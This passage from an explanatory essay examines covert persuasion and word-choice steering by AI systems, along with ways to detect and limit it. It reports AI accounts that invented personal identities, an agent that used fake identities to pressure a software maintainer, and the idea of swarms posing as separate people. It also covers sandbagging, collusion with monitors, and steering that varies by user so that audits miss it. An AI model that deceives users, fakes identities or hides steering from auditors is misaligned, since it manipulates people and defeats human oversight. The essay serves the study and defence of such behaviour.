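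The claimed result is hard to evaluate. People did not know they were taking part or arguing with a machine, which makes the experiment more realistic than the laboratory studies. But they had come to the forum to hear objections, so they were unusually open to persuasion. A delta is a public gesture made soon after reading, so it may not show a lasting change of mind, and the shifts measured in laboratories mostly faded within months. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, but the comparison was with ordinary commenters, who don't choose their replies this way. Nobody can redo the main comparisons from the released archive, because it doesn't record which model wrote each comment or what type of reply it was.

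Jaidka and Ahmed studied how the accounts argued. About 93 percent of the comments disagreed with or corrected the poster, and 73 percent conceded a point or partly agreed, so many did both. Three quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. Nearly two thirds appealed to personal experience, and 43 percent claimed an identity in the first person. Any such claim was made up, since a language model has no job, family or past. Inventing an identity would have been a much more serious deception than slanting the choice of words.

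A language model assigned these labels, and Jaidka and Ahmed based their description of human comments on earlier studies rather than on the same discussions. Their summary also stresses confirmation bias, although they found it in only 24 percent of comments, less often than four other biases. They did not compare the comments that earned deltas with those that didn't, so we can't tell from their analysis which tactics worked.

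The experiment is stronger evidence that AI accounts can go undetected than that they can persuade people. More than 30 AI accounts argued for four months with people who enjoy finding flaws in arguments, and the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them.

### The swarm forecast and its critics

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) predicts a much more capable kind of operation. The 22 researchers, who include Nick Bostrom, define a swarm as a group of AI agents that coordinate while posing as separate people. One operator could run thousands of personas that join a community, adopt its slang, post at irregular times and stay for years. The agents would constantly test variations of their messages and share the successful ones.

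They consider false consensus the most immediate danger. If people in many unrelated groups hear the same opinion from neighbours who seem independent, they may conclude that most people hold it. A swarm could also make a minority look large enough to change a social convention.

Schroeder and colleagues first circulated the forecast in June 2025, and parts of it have since come true. The People's Mojahedin operation had agents with shared memory, and the business that Anthropic exposed in 2025 already let an AI manage its personas' behaviour. But many operations remain clumsy. One network of about 70 fake news sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, a pattern that a swarm should avoid. Schroeder and colleagues expect humans to keep steering swarms for now, and concede that even self-improving ones would need measurable feedback,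 which so far has mostly been likes and views.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had questioned the premise behind such forecasts in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argue that a shortage of misinformation never limited its influence. Anyone who wants false stories can already find plenty, while most people pay little attention to them and prefer familiar news sources. If demand and distribution limit misinformation's influence, making it cheaper to produce changes little. Improving its quality may not increase its influence much either, because crude falsehoods already satisfy the people who look for them.

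The best data on how deceptive posts spread come from before language models. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's internal records to study 49 deceptive networks, some political and some run for profit. The networks reached at least 37 million American Facebook users, or 15 percent of active adult users, but three networks accounted for over 70 percent of them. These three spread mainly because users with no connection to them shared their posts. One group from Kosovo had only a hijacked comedy page and six fake accounts, but other people shared its posts hundreds of thousands of times.

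So a network could reach a large audience with little content, as Simon and colleagues would expect, but it needed posts that strangers wanted to share. Among people who saw anything from these networks in the weeks before the election, the networks' posts made up an average of 0.3 percent of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Appel and colleagues measured only what people saw. Schroeder and colleagues themselves note that field experiments find "modest, if any, attitude shifts", and that Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016 had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout.

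However, the argument about supply applies less strongly to a swarm than to many fake articles. A swarm might write posts that more people want to share, or build up its own followers over years by being pleasant and useful. It could also talk with people one at a time, which in experiments persuades them more than a written message does. It is unclear whether swarms can do this on real platforms, and the operations exposed by late 2026 show little sign of it.

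### Campaigns that nobody has caught

People directed nearly all of these operations. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described the incident that comes closest to an AI deceiving someone for its own purposes. An agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. Several apparent strangers making the same demand create, on a small scale, the false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear. If the fake identities were the agent's own idea, this kind of deception doesn't require a human propagandist. But the maintainer refused, and pressuring one person into one decision is far easier than shifting a population's opinions over years.

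The record is also skewed towards operations that were easy to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 careless campaigns and 100 careful ones, and investigators detect 80 percent of the careless and 5 percent of the careful. They would know of 85 campaigns, 94 percent of them careless. Some real operators were very careless. The Iranian ones hid their location with foreign phone numbers, then told Claude which institution they worked for. Anthropic also says that it chose its most notable and novel cases to publish, so these may be more impressive than the average operation that was caught, though still less impressive than the best undetected ones.

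Investigators also relied on reading what operators typed into ChatGPT or Claude, which might not be possible in other cases. An operator who runs an open model on private computers leaves no such record with an AI company, and OpenAI reports that the Chinese programme against dissidents used locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. An AI pursuing its own goal would have no reason to explain it to another company's chatbot. The AI's developer would still have its conversations with users, but would have to find the slant in them without a written statement of its goal.

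Most of the exposed campaigns had to build an audience from nothing, and they usually failed to do so. A popular assistant already has users who bring it questions, often trust it, and read its answers without anyone having to share them first. The poor results of fake accounts on X are therefore weak evidence of how much such an assistant could influence its own users, and the experiments with biased autocomplete and sales chatbots are better evidence.

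## Detecting and limiting covert steering

Someone's chance of finding a slant in an assistant's wording depends on how much of its output they can see. Users see only their own conversations and have nothing to compare them with. Linguists see published text, which mixes the work of several assistants with that of people who use none, and rarely shows which is which. An outside auditor can ask an assistant any question thousands of times, but can't see what it tells other people. The developer can see the answers, the training data, the hidden instructions and the weights. But no company has enough staff to read a billion conversations, and researchers can only partly interpret the weights.

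### How much text it takes to see a word shift

Suppose a word normally appears 4 times per million words, and a linguist compares 10 million words published before a certain date with 10 million published after it. The first sample should contain the word about 40 times. If its use has doubled, the second should contain it about 80 times. Statisticians compare the difference with the amount by which such counts typically differ by chance, which is roughly the square root of their sum:

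*z* = (80 − 40) / √(80 + 40) ≈ 3.7

A *z* of 3 or more, in either direction, occurs by chance about once in 370 comparisons, so a doubling stands out clearly. A rise of 10 percent is much harder to find. If a word appears *f* times per million words and its use rises by a fraction *d*, the number of words needed in each sample, in millions, is

*N* = *z*² × (2 + *d*) / (*f* × *d*²)

For *f* = 4, *d* = 0.1 and *z* = 3, this gives about 470 million words. The linguist would count roughly 1,890 uses before the date and 2,080 after it. The change would be harder to detect in published text, which mixes assistants' writing with people's. If assistants wrote a fifth of it and only they used the word 10 percent more often, overall use would rise by 2 percent, and each sample would need more than 11 billion words.

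An auditor who already suspects a particular word needs much less text, because they can limit the check to places in an assistant's answers where that word or a synonym would fit. The table gives the sample size at which *z* would average 3.

| Change | Where the observer looks | Needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| A word used 4 times per million doubles | Published text | 7 million words |
| The same word rises by 10 percent | Published text | 470 million words |
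| It rises by 10 percent only in the fifth that AI wrote | Published text | 11 billion words |
| "Relocation" rises from 7 to 9 percent of the places where it fits | One assistant's answers | 3,300 places |
| The same rise, but for an unknown 2 percent of users | One assistant's answers | 7.3 million places |

These figures are optimistic. The formula treats each use of a word as independent, but "relocation" may appear twenty times in one article about evictions. If this clustering triples the variance, the linguist needs three times as much text. A linguist who doesn't know which word to suspect also has to test every word. Among 50,000 words whose true rates had not changed, nearly 70 would still appear to have risen by chance at a threshold of *z* = 3.

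Language also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and larger samples don't solve this problem. A new housing law could make "relocation" far more common. Comparing it with a synonym, as in the podcast research, helps because the law should make "eviction" more common too. If "relocation" becomes more common while "eviction" becomes less common, the law is a less likely explanation, though people may have come to prefer the milder term on their own.

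### Steering that differs from user to user

A count across all of an assistant's answers works best if the system treats everyone alike. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026), a theoretical paper by a consultant in São Paulo, describes a system that estimates how receptive each user is and pushes harder on those likely to give way. If such a system raised the share of "relocation" from 7 to 9 percent for only one user in fifty, the overall share would rise to only 7.04 percent. If it made the word more common for half its users and equally less common for the other half, the overall share would not change, and the count would not reveal the steering however large the sample.

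Auditors could look for such differences with paired prompts, which ask the same question twice and change one detail. They might pose as a committed voter and an undecided one, and compare many answers to each. Camargo proposes a similar test for hidden advertising. An auditor repeatedly asks an assistant to compare brand A with brand B, then brand B with brand A, and checks whether it consistently favors one of them. For political subjects, he suggests using software to score how close each answer is to one of two opposing frames, such as security and liberty.

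These tests are sensible, but their results would be hard to interpret. Brand A may win in both orders because it is the better product. Camargo would control for the facts about each brand, but people may disagree about which facts matter. He treats neither political frame as neutral and would measure only whether a system consistently prefers one, but such a preference could have an innocent explanation. The scoring software may also be slanted. An honest assistant should sometimes give a tenant and a landlord different answers because they need different advice.

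The auditor also has to guess which details about a user the system responds to. With 20 yes-or-no details, there are about a million combinations. Auditing a random sample of real conversations avoids this guess. If 2 percent of conversations contain manipulation that a reader would recognise, a sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But a reader can't recognise a slight preference for one word from a single conversation, so the auditor would have to group conversations by type of user and compare the groups. That requires access to private conversations and personal data, which normally only the developer has.

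A capable system might also behave differently when it recognised a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls this "sandbagging" and lists it among the problems that need more research, along with models colluding with the AI systems that oversee them. Such collusion would be a serious problem here because auditors would need AI to help them read enough conversations. Even without collusion, a monitor that was a copy of the assistant would share its habits and might not flag "relocation" as odd.

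Sampling past conversations makes sandbagging harder, since the system doesn't know at the time which ones an auditor will read. Audits can also limit steering even if they never detect any. An auditor who checked 3.3 million places in each sample could detect a rise from 7 percent to about 7.06 percent. To stay hidden from this auditor, a system would have to keep any increase smaller than that, at least for the words and groups of users it expected the auditor to check.

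### The attribution problem

Finding a slant does not reveal its source, which could be the training data, the raters' preferences, hidden instructions, documents the assistant looked up, or an aim of the model's own. Camargo focuses on another possible source, software that changes the probabilities of words while the model is writing. This software leaves the model itself unchanged and uses no hidden instructions that a user could extract.

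A model gives every possible next word a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model gives a word the probability *P* and the operator wants *Q*, the software adds ln(*Q* / *P*) to the word's score. Raising "relocation" from 7 to 9 percent means adding about 0.25 to its score and subtracting about 0.02 from every other word's. A different model that learned in training to choose "relocation" 9 percent of the time would produce exactly the same probabilities, so nobody could tell the two systems apart from their answers alone.

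Some companies already change probabilities in this way for the harmless purpose of watermarking text. Their software slightly favours a secret, changing set of words so that they can later recognise text their models wrote. Camargo uses this to argue that steering by the same means is technically feasible, but he doesn't claim that any major company does it.

His proof is correct but describes a worst case, in which the two systems match perfectly in every context. Real methods would probably match less closely. Software that favoured "relocation" everywhere would also favour it in answers about moving for a new job, whereas a hidden instruction about housing policy probably would not affect those answers. Camargo acknowledges that controlled experiments, response times and access to a model's probabilities can narrow down the cause.

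A slant in a model's word choice is easier to trace with access to the system. A developer can run the model without its hidden instructions and other software. If the slant disappears, it came from something added to the model, and the company's records may show who added it. If the slant remains, the developer can compare versions from before and after post-training, as Juzek and Ward did with Llama. But this only shows at which stage the slant appeared. A slant that emerged in post-training could reflect the raters' taste, an employee's deliberate choice or an aim of the model's own. Training the model against the slant and watching whether it returns would be more informative.

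Camargo also proposes that companies prove which system they are running. Secure hardware would compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights, the software and its settings, then sign it along with the date. A fuller version would also cover hidden instructions and the documents an assistant can look up. An auditor who tested the system in March could then confirm that users were still getting the same one in June.

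This would make it harder for a company to show auditors a clean version and give users a different one. But Camargo points out that the signature doesn't show that the system is fair. It also offers little protection against a model with its own aim, since the fingerprint would still match if the approved weights were slanted. The system would also be a lot of work to maintain, because an assistant that searches the web has no fixed set of documents and auditors would have to review every change of instructions.

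### What developers test for

Developers mostly test how well a model could manipulate people if told to, and they disagree about how much priority this deserves. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached the "medium" level for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

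Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, the company can measure the relevant ability, and the harm would not be possible without advanced AI. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but doesn't say which ones it fails. Gradual changes in opinion would not easily meet several of them, especially immediacy.

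OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, bans their use for political campaigning, and investigates influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even listed persuasion as a topic for further research. The criticism is fair because that list is meant for risks OpenAI can't yet measure well. But keeping persuasion as a tracked risk might have achieved little, since slanted wording would probably never have reached a threshold designed for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths.

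OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The changes described in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern monitoring and safeguards during training, and followed incidents involving hacking rather than persuasion. On 29 October, the company updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The new version lists honesty and human agency among five core values and says models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Covert steering would clearly violate these principles, but OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow them.

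In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to the dangerous abilities in its own framework. The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) still calls the threshold for this ability exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably lead to severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

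The company classifies manipulation as misuse, so the threshold concerns what a person could do with the model. A separate level covers models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their situation, to undermine human control. The 2026 version introduced lower warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation. A model that could shift beliefs only slightly would therefore not reach any manipulation threshold, however many people used it.

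Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for such models, partly because manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself. That is reasonable if people notice the manipulation, but covert steering is meant to go unnoticed. The company also considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own employees, but these wouldn't help if management ordered the steering. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

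The company told Axios that it does run experiments with people (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) published a design in March in which researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a conversation with "explicit" steering, a conversation with "non-explicit" steering, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again, test behaviour and tell participants what the study was about. They record both how well manipulation works and how often the model attempts it. The second measure is more useful for detecting covert steering, because a model can be very persuasive without attempting manipulation. But like the autocomplete experiments, this design would miss a change that takes years.

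The UK government's AI Security Institute helped run the large persuasion experiments of 2025 and the later contest between AI and expert persuaders. It doesn't sell chatbots, so its results are a useful check on those of companies that do. However, those studies measured how much influence an assistant could have if told to persuade, not whether assistants favour one side in everyday use.

### Whether European law would prohibit it

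Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation by AI. It has applied since 2 February 2025, as European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, break the ban down into four conditions that must all hold:

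1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The law does not require anyone to have intended the manipulation, so it could apply to an AI that steered people without its developer's knowledge. The European Commission's guidelines specifically mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human ratings, although a company has some protection if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions. The guidelines also describe a system that recognises when it is being evaluated and pauses its bad behaviour until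 the evaluation ends.

Slow drift in wording might meet the second condition. The Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones that leave people unaware of the influence, how it works or its effect on their opinions. Its examples are mostly images and sounds too brief or faint to notice, but they also include drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. People can see a loaded word, so a company could argue that it isn't subliminal.

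The third and fourth conditions are harder to meet. The Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour and excludes "a minor influence". It is mainly concerned with physical, psychological and financial harms, which do not include a changed opinion about housing policy. One of its examples is harm caused by chatbots that encourage self-harm. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* gives the same example.

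Camargo raises the possibility that effects too small to matter individually could add up to a large one across a population. The guidelines partly allow for this, because authorities should consider cumulative effects, how long the harm lasts and how many people it affects. But they also require the effect on each individual to be material and significant, and they call for a narrow reading of the ban because the fines are high. A shift of one percentage point in public opinion would therefore probably not be enough to trigger the ban.

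The ban would fit better if the steering led to a particular damaging decision. Suppose an assistant repeatedly described an eviction as a "relocation opportunity" and left out the tenant's right to compensation, and tenants signed away thousands of euros as a result. An authority could identify the decision, the loss and the missing fact, but it would still have to learn about the practice. Although anyone can file a complaint, people who don't know an assistant has steered them have no reason to.

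Camargo suggests requiring companies to disclose any software or instructions that systematically favour certain products, arguments or frames. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some transparency about how online platforms rank and recommend content. Disclosure to auditors would probably be more useful than another notice for users, since warnings and labels have mostly failed to reduce AI's influence in experiments. But companies could only disclose steering they knew about.

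### Rivals, second opinions and editors

Competing assistants dilute one another's influence and also let people compare answers. Comparison works well for spotting differences in what assistants claim or omit. For example, a tenant who asks two assistants will probably notice if only one mentions the right to compensation. Small differences in wording are harder to judge, because a tenant who sees "relocation" in one answer and "eviction" in another learns very little about either system's habits. A rival company could collect the few thousand examples needed to reveal the difference, and it would have a commercial reason to publish them.

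Two assistants that agree may still share a slant, as the three rival models did when their rewrites all sounded more Democratic. Competition therefore protects people better against one company's private agenda than against habits common to the whole industry. It can even make some habits worse, because if users prefer flattery, a company that removes it may lose them to one that doesn't.

Newspapers and broadcasters offer other descriptions of the same events, and Chong and Druckman's experiments suggest that opposing frames can offset each other. But even when there are many outlets, they may not choose their wording independently. The Associated Press's ban on "illegal immigrant" changed the wording in many papers at once. If many newsrooms drafted their articles with the same assistant, they would have a similar weakness and might not know it.

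Editors can limit covert steering by deciding which words their publication uses. A newsroom's style guide can require "eviction" instead of "relocation", and simple software can flag every "relocation" before publication. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to prove where the word came from. But it only works for words that somebody has thought to check. Editors will also find it easier to fix a bad word in a polished draft than to notice a missing argument, though one who has reported on housing for years might ask why the draft never mentions compensation.
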